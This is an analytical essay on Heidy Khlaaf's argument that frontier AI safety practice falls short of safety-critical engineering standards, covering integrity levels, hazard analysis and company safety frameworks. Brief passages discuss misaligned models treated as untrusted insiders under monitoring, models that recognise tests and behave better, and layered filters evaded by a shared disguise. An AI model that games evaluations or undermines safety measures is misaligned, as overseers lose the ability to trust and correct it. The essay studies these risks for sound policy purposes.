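# Heidy Khlaaf and the AI Now Institute on whether frontier AI meets the standards of safety-critical engineering

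## How safety-critical industries show that a system is safe, and Khlaaf's first work on AI (to 2022)

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill people or do serious damage, such as reactor protection systems, flight controls and railway signals. Over several decades, the industries that run these systems have settled on a way to show that a system is safe enough before anyone may operate it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies have adopted this practice's vocabulary ("safety", "safety case", "red teaming") but not its methods, agreed limits on risk or independent scrutiny.

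### From a stated use to permission to operate

The details differ between nuclear power, aviation and rail, but the order of work is broadly the same. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it for aircraft flight control. Engineers start by describing where the system will work and what it must do there. For an autopilot, this description covers the aeroplane, the weather, the pilots, the sensors and the ways they fail, and a requirement such as keeping the plane within some range of a chosen altitude. The use has to come first because the harm happens in the environment. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

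Engineers next list the hazards. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, such as an autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. They then rate the risk of each hazard, which combines the probability that it leads to harm with how severe the harm would be.

A rating is useful only when compared with a standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) distinguishes risk tolerance, how much risk a society or a person is willing to bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. The threshold follows from the tolerance, which engineers cannot calculate. People accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths on trains or aircraft. Britain's published principles for deciding what is tolerable grew out of a public inquiry into nuclear safety. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis,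 thought technologists should quantify the risks and leave the decision to others. British practice also requires the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so even below the threshold, a developer must add a further safeguard unless its cost is out of proportion to the safety it would bring.

When a risk is too high, engineers remove the hazard or design a safety function, a part of the system meant to prevent or limit the harm. Safety functions introduce hazards too. For example, a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can fail. The engineers therefore return to their list of hazards and repeat the process until they find no new ones.

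The developer then assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Outsiders look for flaws in it. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, calls for a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, preferably by methods the suppliers did not use. For the most critical systems, people independent of that team have to judge whether its checks were adequate. The case and the findings go to the regulator, which decides whether the plant may run.

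Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that were wrong or incomplete, and say none came from an implementation that failed to meet its requirements. For example, the designers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function involved in fatal Boeing 737 crashes, had not dealt with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Testing the software against its requirements would not have exposed this omission.

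### Random failures, systematic failures and the four integrity levels

When physical parts wear out and break, engineers call these random failures, and they can predict how often to expect them from records of many identical parts. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a fault in the design and recur whenever the same conditions return. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of two threads of a program that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Adding a spare works well for hardware such as a pump, but it is less useful for software because a second copy of a program, given the same inputs, tends to fail along with the original.

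Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain that a software failure probability is the chance that normal operation brings up an input on which the program is defective. The same program therefore has a different failure probability when its pattern of use changes.

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Each of the four levels sets how rarely a function may fail on demand, and the hazard analysis determines which level a function has to reach. Khlaaf and Myers West tabulate the levels as follows:

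| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

ONR limits the reliability that operators can claim for software. Unless the operator offers a robust justification, inspectors should accept no failure probability below about 0.3 for a computer-based system. With current techniques, they should accept no claim below 0.0001 for any single computer-based safety system, which only just reaches SIL 4. The Sizewell B nuclear power station needed 0.0000001 for its reactor protection as a whole. Its safety case combined roughly 0.001 from a computer-based system with 0.0001 from a simple hardware one. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems do not tend to fail on the same demands,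 and ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate this for a pair of complex computer systems.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails on less than a fraction 0.0001 of demands, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. If the system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when N is about ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p.

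ONR recommends 99% confidence for such tests, which raises the 3 to 4.6 and the 30,000 to about 46,000. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 at that confidence level. If the program fails once, the testers have to correct it and start again, because the corrected program is a new one. The method is impractical for the most demanding aviation targets. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, which would require three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

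Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions that IEC 61508 attaches to such tests. The mix of trials must match the mix of real demands, no trial may affect another, and testers must have an adequate way of detecting every failure. A reactor protection system meets these conditions unusually well. Engineers can list the events that should trigger it, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so it starts from the same state every time. The right response to a simulated emergency is also easy to recognise, since the reactor should shut down.

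Most software is messier than that, so nuclear regulators' common position, which ONR publishes, is that assessors cannot judge software by testing the finished code alone and must also look at how people specified, designed and wrote it.

This kind of testing is harder to apply to a large language model than to a protection system. Running 30,000 prompts costs little, but nobody can draw them in proportion to real use when the model has no fixed use and users keep finding new ones after release. Deciding whether an open-ended answer is a failure may take an expert. Each retraining also produces a different system, so the earlier trials no longer count. A company could still pick one use, such as sorting invoices, sample from it properly and get a reliability figure that applies only to that use.

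Khlaaf points out that developers also cannot rely on the quality of the development process, as they do with ordinary software, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Bloomfield and Rushby find problems at both the start and the end of the traditional process. Early on, engineers need a known environment in order to list hazards, and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then put to many uses, don't have one. Later, engineers must verify the system, which depends on understanding how the implementation works, and they lack that understanding for machine learning of any kind. Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for the traditional approach. They propose taking a set of representative applications through the whole process, and surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly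 and that catch its mistakes.

### Khlaaf's training and the hazard analysis of Codex

Khlaaf earned her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. According to the AI Now Institute, she has led safety audits under IEC 61508 and the aviation software standard DO-178C, on systems from drones to large nuclear power plants. By 2020 she was working on self-driving vehicles at Adelard, a London safety consultancy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), which Khlaaf co-edited, warned that some machine-learning components, such as vision systems, may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. It also noted that some firms entering the field had expertise in machine learning but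 no familiarity with classical safety engineering.

She then worked at OpenAI and left in 2021, according to a New York Times article that the AI Now Institute lists. She later directed the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits before joining AI Now.

At OpenAI, Khlaaf studied Codex, a language model that the company had trained further on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the main findings of a hazard analysis of the model. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. All of Khlaaf's co-authors were at OpenAI.

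They began by testing what Codex could do, which they admit seems backwards. A conventional risk assessment relies on engineers already knowing what a system can do and how it typically fails, but nobody knew this for a model like Codex. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It solved none of the problems that required several processes to run at once and stay synchronised.

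For the risk ratings they adapted MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Under that standard engineers eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk where they cannot, and it defines thresholds for acceptable risk. The Codex team kept the practice of crossing a severity category with a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable". They rewrote the severity categories, because they found the existing definitions too narrow for what language models can do. Four kinds of harm lie behind the new ones:

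- direct harm, which includes psychological injury, damage to property and infringement of human rights
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discriminatory harm
- "consequential error", where the model's output leads people or institutions into misjudgements that lower someone's quality of life

The wording is loose in places. For example, the catastrophic category includes "direct harm" alongside death, but the definition of direct harm is broad enough to include a bout of distress or a small loss of property.

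In a simplified sample of the ratings, the team judged that hostile states or groups using Codex to help build weapons systems would be catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified problems. That rating would hold only while the model remained this limited, so the team called for continuous evaluation over the life of the product. The team rated two other hazards critical and probable, a combination that on its scale means stopping operations immediately. One was code that encodes bias against some groups, and the other was code that adds further bugs when the user's own code already has one. Controls such as documentation, blocked completions and security tools would lower the probability of each by one step, to a level at which upper management decides whether to accept the risk. Khlaaf would later attack the practice of leaving this decision to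 the company.

Besides faulty code, the full list of hazards includes programmers who trust the model so much that they stop checking its work ("falling asleep at the wheel"), unclear liability for licensed code that the model reproduces, cheaper disinformation and surveillance, lost programming jobs, and the energy the models consume. The authors recommended ALARP for choosing among remedies and set no order of priority.

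Since the data for calculating probabilities often did not exist, the team estimated them from its capability tests. Such estimates can rank hazards, but they cannot support a claim that a probability is, say, 0.0001. A year later, Khlaaf herself found that the framework's sources of hazard, with headings as broad as "application" and "system design", were too general for identifying hazards systematically, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework to a general model with many uses. As a remedy, she proposed a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system should work properly.

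## The 2023 paper: what a risk assessment of an AI system should contain

Khlaaf proposed the operational design domain (ODD) for AI in a March 2023 paper, while she worked at Trail of Bits. The firm had a commercial interest in the method, because a week later it launched a business assessing AI systems for clients, and its *We need a new way to measure AI security* presented her paper as part of the launch. The paper has been on the preprint server arXiv since June 2026. Much of it deals with terms and techniques that Khlaaf thinks AI developers took from safety and security engineering without the context that made them work.

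### A system that works as intended can still do harm

Khlaaf begins with alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. She argues that in engineering terms this is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety means keeping the system from harming people, property or the natural environment. Engineers ask what harm the system could do even if it met its requirements, then add safety functions to make that harm less likely or less severe.

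Her example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane for a turn. A car could do this every time and still force a cyclist to swerve. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers would not arrive at that rule by improving how the car chooses lanes, because it depends on considering who else is on the road.

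Khlaaf says that developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by defining it as a system doing what it was intended to do. She later called this kind of redefinition "safety revisionism". She argues that alignment is not even a subset of safety, and that a well-meant specification still needs a risk assessment.

Many alignment researchers would accept that alignment is not enough. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a very capable system that faithfully served malicious operators would give them dangerous power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) lists misalignment as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, mistakes and "structural" harms, which no single person or system causes.

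They disagree with Khlaaf about misaligned systems. They would say that a system pursuing goals nobody intended is itself a hazard. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a misaligned system as one that isn't trying to do what people want, and gave the example of a system working at cross purposes to humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek it. They call this argument credible but not established. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering can deal with an AI system's mistakes, because no adversary is involved, but they want different defences for misalignment because the system itself may be the adversary.

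Under Khlaaf's definitions, an unintended goal is a hazard because it can lead a system to cause harm. She also says safety has to cover failures to meet the intent. In the 2022 Codex analysis, Khlaaf and colleagues listed "Alignment" as a separate source of hazards and included under it the model's tendency to add bugs to code that already had some. Her objection therefore works against treating alignment as proof of safety, but not against treating misalignment as a danger. Her statement that alignment is not a subset of safety is too broad if she means it as an objection to both.

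Her method, though, does little to help an assessor find this kind of hazard. It has no standard heading for what a model has learned to pursue, although assessors may add alignment properties as an optional one. Later work has not settled how to record such hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats a wrongly specified goal as a well-established hazard, but asks whether frontier safety analysts count it only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, denied that AI has goals of its own and blamed the human values imprinted on it. Another thought it enough that a system can act outside human intention and cause harm, however one describes its inner workings, and this is all that a hazard analysis needs.

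### Methods made for machine parts and for attackers

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace the consequences for the whole machine. In 2020 Raji, Smart and colleagues explored using it in companies' internal audits of their algorithms. Khlaaf objects that the technique relies on measured rates of random failure, such as the mean time between breakdowns, whereas software failures are systematic. She also objects that examining parts one at a time misses emergent failures, which arise from how parts interact.

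In one of Khlaaf's sample hazards, a calculation in a self-driving car loses precision and returns "not a number". The value passes into the speed limit in the planning software, and the car accelerates out of control. No part has worn out, so there is no breakdown rate to look up.

In her summary, Khlaaf calls FMEA and similar methods unsuitable for AI-based systems, but in the body of the paper she gives FMEA a place at component level, inside a wider assessment. The second position is easier to defend, because engineers can list failure modes without attaching rates to them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, point to HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through prompts such as "omission" or "too much" and ask what each would mean for their system. Other engineers have adapted it to the vision systems of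 self-driving cars, and McDermid and colleagues suggest similar prompts for general-purpose models. For "distributional shift", where conditions differ from those in training, an assessor would ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could send a car on an unsafe path.

Khlaaf objects to assessing the safety of AI systems with methods from security engineering. Security engineers protect a system from its environment, particularly from attackers, whereas safety engineers protect the environment from the system. She thinks companies are using the wrong methods when they run "bug bounties" for biased outputs or rank harms with a threat-scoring scheme such as DREAD. Such schemes score individual vulnerabilities and miss design faults, and she cites research that found the scores subjective.

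Khlaaf grants that safety and security overlap, since an attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm, and she would include threat modelling in a larger safety assessment. The two fields have since become harder to separate. Shah and colleagues treat a possibly misaligned model as an "untrusted insider" and contain it with monitoring and access control borrowed from computer security. They use security methods to protect the world from the system, which Khlaaf considers the role of safety.

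Khlaaf makes a similar point about the term "red teaming". In security, red teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf thinks a better name is probably boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs at the edges of what a system should handle. She says the distinction matters because the security term implies a rigour that the exercise may lack, and customers may rely on it. Changing the name would also raise a practical difficulty, because testers can only probe a system's boundaries if someone has defined them.

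Khlaaf had used "red teaming" in the AI sense herself. The Codex analysis lists "red teaming exercises" as a way to check that the controls on biased code work. Practice has also moved somewhat towards the security meaning. Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards and keeping it separate from the people who build them. This is a more serious test of the safeguards, but it still does not test how a whole organisation reacts to an attack.

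### Five categories for finding hazards

Carmakers state an ODD because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine general properties and leave out these operating conditions. She therefore proposes a version of the ODD for AI, with five categories. The last column below gives her entries for a skin-cancer classifier, a program that judges from an image whether a mark on the skin is cancerous.

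| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The field of use, such as law, finance or defence | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses and those who label it | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system or its surroundings through which the hazard arises, from sensors to source code | Training data |
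| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose, including data, money and staff | Data |

Assessors choose an application and then ask what could go wrong when the categories and subcategories combine. They must consider every one, even where they expect no risk. The "users" heading includes nine roles for a human in the loop, among them the "warm body", because Khlaaf thinks companies often put a person into a process without saying what the person is for. Covering so many categories brings up harms that testing the model's accuracy would never reveal. Another of her sample entries, for example, concerns workers who label hateful material for training and may develop post-traumatic stress.

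Khlaaf's version of the ODD is looser than a carmaker's, which specifies where the vehicle may drive. Her categories mix conditions of use with parts of the system and things at stake, so on their own they work better as a checklist for finding hazards than as a limit on use. The checklist has 17 fields of application, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make 2,261 combinations even without counting users or vectors. McDermid and colleagues think classical safety work, which is mostly done by hand, is intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI without software to help.

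### Scoring the skin-cancer classifier

Assessors rate each hazard by severity and frequency, as the Codex team did. Khlaaf calls the result a risk index. It is a code such as 2B and not a quantity, even though she describes it as a product of probability and severity. She takes the grid from *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military standard behind the Codex analysis, which attaches a level of risk to each code:

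| Frequency over a system's life | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Frequent (often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional (at some time) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable (generally below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

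The hazard in the skin-cancer entry is that the training data do not properly represent some groups. The trigger is someone using the classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is that it classifies a cancer as benign or misses it. Khlaaf rates this 2B, which fits because her "critical" category covers discrimination that may cause physical harm, as well as serious errors that affect many people.

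But a missed cancer can kill, and death counts as catastrophic, so an assessor could just as well write 1B. Under the decision rules of the Codex analysis, both 2B and 1B mean stopping operations. The choice matters if safeguards make the harm one level less frequent, because upper management may accept the risk at 2C, while 1C still means stopping.

Khlaaf's template leaves the mitigation and the second score blank. The example below, which is not from her paper, fills them in. It follows the military standard's order of preference for mitigations, which puts removing a hazard first and warnings near the bottom.

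- **Remove the hazard:** restrict the product to skin tones on which testers have shown that it works. Other patients then get no benefit from it, which needs an entry of its own.
- **Change the design:** collect images of darker skin with confirmed diagnoses, retrain the classifier, and measure missed cancers separately for each skin tone.
- **Add a safeguard:** make the software refuse images unlike those in its training data and refer these patients to a dermatologist.
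- **Warn the user:** display the rate of missed cancers for the patient's skin tone.

The illustrative second score is 2C. Severity stays the same because a missed cancer does as much damage as before. Frequency drops by one level, as it did for biased code in the Codex analysis.

Testers would need evidence to justify the drop. To claim with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of cancers in one group, they need to test it on about 300 confirmed cancers from that group with no misses. Even then, the product could miss about 100 such cancers if it examined 10,000. The military standard describes each frequency level one way for a single item and another way for a whole fleet. For software with millions of users, the choice between these descriptions can move a score by several levels. Khlaaf does not say which one assessors should use.

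It is also unclear whether 2C would be good enough. Khlaaf tells assessors to repeat the process until they have eliminated "all undesirable risk", and the Codex rules label 2C "undesirable". If she means the same thing by the word, a critical hazard has to become improbable, which means a rate below one in a million, and this kind of classifier cannot come close to that. Elsewhere she asks only that developers address risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which would let them stop sooner.

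### A score that depends on judgement

Khlaaf places the estimation of likelihood "beyond the scope of this paper" and leaves it to future work in fields from machine learning to social science. She also grants that tolerable risk is hard to set for these models, because their failures are new and vary from run to run. Without measured frequencies or an external limit on acceptable risk, the index relies on the assessors' judgement, so the criticism she repeats against DREAD, that its scores are subjective, applies to her index too. Her own ratings differ between the Codex analysis, where a model that produces biased code starts at "probable", and an informal 2023 example she derived from it, where biased language-model output is rated "occasional".

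A more awkward problem is that Khlaaf's index uses the general grid of severity and frequency from *MIL-STD-882E*, the standard she builds on, even though that standard has a separate method for software. According to the standard, assessors of software cannot rely solely on severity and probability, because they have no historical data from which to estimate how often a single software function fails. They have to rate how much control the software exercises, from full autonomy down to no effect on safety, and combine this with severity to determine how deeply engineers must analyse and test it. The standard's reason for treating software separately is close to Khlaaf's own case against hardware methods.

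Khlaaf recommends software methods alongside the index and wants to extend them to the origins of the training data, but they do not affect the score. Adopting the standard's software grid would have been more consistent, but it would have conflicted with her own point that the usual ways of gaining confidence in software do not carry over to machine learning.

The table of hazards is still useful without reliable scores. A developer who fills in the skin-cancer entry has to write down who may be harmed and what the company will do about it, and an outsider can challenge both.

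### When a model has no stated use

An ODD can be defined only if someone can say what the system is for, so it faces the problem that Bloomfield and Rushby raised about foundation models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes evaluating every possible use as intractable.

Khlaaf agrees that such models have so many applications that their risk is impossible to evaluate as a whole, and she concludes that nobody should start by trying. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle that might do anything. She likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, even where the same risk appears in several fields, because its causes and consequences may differ.

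This is a good answer for a hospital that wants to use a language model to sort referrals, because the hospital can name the patients, the staff and the consequences of an error. But it may not do so. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, warns that a general model lets an organisation deploy a tool without describing the task. For a public chatbot, whose users choose the task after release, the analogy provides a rule about what to approve but no way to assess the product. If regulators took the rule literally, they could not approve an open-ended chatbot. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) comes close to accepting this when it calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical settings.

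Developers could also try to force a general model to stay within limits. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) pairs a general model with a small one trained only on the permitted domain, to guarantee that the combination stays inside it. The reason to keep the general model is accuracy. In a test on an artificial character-manipulation task, it was about 30% more accurate than a small model trained for the task. Such a guarantee would give Khlaaf's assessors a boundary to work with, but it would not rule out answers that are on topic and dangerously wrong.

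Regulators do certify aircraft engines separately from aeroplanes, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that a foundation model could be certified in the same way, with each application building on the result. Their doubt comes partly from experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to a single wheel, a pair of wheels or an axle. Analysing it for all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

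McDermid and colleagues also identify risks that separate assessments would miss. If the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries all failed in the same way at the same time, each regulator would see only its own part. They would leave specific applications to the existing regulators, much as Khlaaf proposes, and have national AI regulators handle uses that belong to no single industry and failures that spread across several.

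## The case against the companies' safety frameworks and safety cases (2023 to mid-2025)

In mid-2023, Khlaaf's work began to shift from how to assess an AI system to who should assess it, and who should decide how much risk people have to accept. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf objected that the agency's definition of an audit left out independence, which other fields consider crucial. The definition also had auditors compare systems with accepted benchmarks. She wanted them to check specific claims the developer had made and would be held accountable for, because a benchmark may have little to do with those claims.

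Her comments also contain the argument behind most of her later work. She argued that if the law sets no limit on risk, the public implicitly accepts whatever limit the developers choose, and developers have an interest in deploying their products. She answered the complaint that regulation slows innovation by saying that under ALARP the objectors have to prove a safeguard is too costly, and that AI developers had offered no such evidence. She was mainly concerned with high-stakes uses, and accepted that a business could set its own threshold for low-harm ones.

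In a TIME article that October, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), Khlaaf accused AI companies of sending conflicting messages about regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, much as nuclear regulators license plants. But he had also said that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate and that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk. Khlaaf replied that nuclear regulators control every part of a plant, down to the concrete, because small failures can compound into a catastrophe. She concluded that companies unable to prevent discrimination or cheap disinformation today are poorly prepared for larger harms.

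This is a reasonable doubt about the companies' competence, but the engineering analogy is weaker. The parts of a reactor belong to one physical system, so an engineer can trace a path from a faulty valve to a meltdown. Khlaaf describes no such path from a biased hiring tool to a disaster. She also opposed Altman's licensing proposal, arguing that AI has no unique software components and that a general scheme would cover much ordinary software. She wanted nuclear methods for high-risk applications of AI.

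### Military models built on data nobody can trace

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (of the messaging organisation Signal) applied the argument to armed forces that adapt commercial foundation models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They thought policymakers worried too much that AI would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. For example, a 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no existing model had used that many, so the order did not cover the models that militaries were already trying out.

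Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a model's training data serve as its specification, because the data determine what it learns. Developers scrape much of this material from the web or buy it from data brokers, and it includes personal information about civilians. A military that builds on such a model cannot establish where the model's behaviour came from. It therefore lacks what safety engineers call traceability, the ability to follow each safety claim back to its requirement, evidence, design decision and data. This lack of traceability could also let an adversary extract personal data from the commercial model and use them to find targets, or tamper with the model's supply chain to reach the military system built on it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and to separate military systems from them.

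The case for separation is strong, because a defence ministry can refuse to buy what it cannot trace. But they go too far in calling debates about publishing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) futile on the grounds that attackers can extract data and imitate a model through its public interface. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards without the developer seeing it.

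### Who sets the tolerance for risk

In their April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West group these complaints under the name "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones, and so taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They are again concerned about military use, where an officer responsible for managing risk may see the words "safety case", assume the term means what it does in defence standards, and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". They give no example of this happening, but they do show evaluation moving away from defence practice. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, tested general capabilities and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

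They cite the risk analyst Starr on who should decide. He wanted technologists to leave that choice to others. He distinguished two ways a society might value harm. A society that simply adds up harm counts one person disabled for a year the same as 365 people disabled for a day each, while one that gives weight to the individual counts the single long disability as worse. Measurement cannot settle which approach is right. In a 1980 paper that appears in Kunreuther's *Risk* (1982), Starr and his colleague Chris Whipple wrote that applying a risk analysis requires social consensus. They expected that where people's intuitions contradict the analysis, only politics could resolve the conflict.

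Khlaaf and Myers West add that Starr saw technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society, and they apply his view to AI companies. "Autocratic" is too strong for firms that set their own limits because legislatures have set none. A legislature can overrule them at any time.

The history of nuclear safety thresholds is also more complicated than their account, in which broad democratic deliberation established the thresholds during the Cold War. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s history of its safety goals, regulators licensed early plants on a finding of "no undue risk" and did not directly address how safe was safe enough. They had no method for quantifying the safety of the main reactor type until 1975. Serious work on numerical goals began only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a committee of experts wrote the first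 trial set. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, written for the RAND Corporation, Solomon and Nelson (1982) reviewed about 90 proposals. They found that the proposed limits on how often a reactor core might melt differed by a factor of 9,000, and they called the choice "highly subjective".

Starr made one of these proposals himself. He worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund, and wanted safety goals to build on the industry's financial interest in protecting its plants, with the regulator checking that companies followed it. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), he suggested an upper bound of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, and a design target of 10^-8.

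Khlaaf and Myers West quote these figures in a footnote that equates 10^-8 with 0.1 deaths per million, when the correct conversion is 0.01. The error already appears in the abstract of Starr's paper, and the NRC repeats it. Solomon and Nelson record the target as 10^-8, so the conversion is probably wrong rather than the target. They also thought the 10,000-fold gap between target and limit might cancel the benefit of having numbers at all.

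An AI company without a numerical threshold in 2025 was roughly where reactor builders had been in 1970, except that the reactor builders needed a public regulator's permission to operate. The comparison supports Khlaaf's demand for independent authority better than her demand for numbers.

Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies in which civil society, legislatures and the judiciary agree on tolerances for AI, including how many deaths are acceptable, though they admit this could take decades. In the meantime, they would hold military AI to existing defence standards, which would rule out many current systems. They reject average human performance as a substitute threshold because AI fails differently and less predictably than people. That is a good reason to look for new hazards but a weaker reason to ignore the comparison, since a machine that replaces a person also removes that person's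 mistakes.

### DeepMind's targets and Anthropic's "affirmative case"

The paper's most specific criticisms are of frontier safety frameworks. In these published policies, companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, listed several levels of protection for a released model. One was a "safety case with red-team validation", in which the company would set a "robustness target" based on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West say this is backwards, because the threshold should come from society's tolerance for risk and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. They also object to DeepMind listing the safety case as a mitigation, since engineers use safety cases to find hazards and show that their mitigations are good enough.

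They quote DeepMind accurately but leave out the next sentence, in which the company said it would deploy the model only after demonstrating that the safeguards met the target it had set.

Their rule that safety cases never produce targets is also too strict. Engineers ordinarily derive a target for one safeguard from a limit on the whole system. The safety case for Sizewell B, for example, split the overall target for reactor protection between two systems. The sounder part of the criticism is that DeepMind had no limit on the whole system from which to derive a target.

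DeepMind had dropped the wording by February 2025, two months before the paper came out. Under the revised framework, developers build safeguards and then argue in a safety case that these are adequate for the risk. An internal governance body has to accept the case before general release. This order is much closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for. The September 2025 version kept the safety-case reviews and extended them to some large internal deployments. In both versions, the company still judged its own case and gave no number for acceptable risk.

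Anthropic's "affirmative case" was meant to support the claim that models will not autonomously try to "strategically undermine our safety measures or cause large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West object that Anthropic did not quantify this claim or define "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe".

This reading is fair. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy did not define an acceptable level. The May 2025 revision kept this commitment.

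Anthropic could reply that any number would be invented. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would make statistical testing unreliable. There is also no history of such failures from which to estimate a rate. Khlaaf's hazard ratings for Codex faced a milder version of this problem. Anthropic would still make the best argument it can and proceed if its own leadership is satisfied. Under the established standards that Khlaaf defends, however, a developer who cannot support the claim may not use the system where lives depend on it.

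### Three safeguards that fail together

Companies often respond to doubts about any one safeguard by adding more. The following calculation, which is not from Khlaaf's work, illustrates what her standard would require of the combined safeguards.

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, puts one filter on what users type and another on what the model answers. Each layer misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, all three miss the same request 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

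Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, perhaps because the company trained all three on similar examples and the same unusual disguise gets past them all. Then 1% of requests get past all three layers because of these shared failures. Each layer also misses about 9% separately, which adds 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, which is roughly eleven times the first figure and meets only the lowest safety integrity level.

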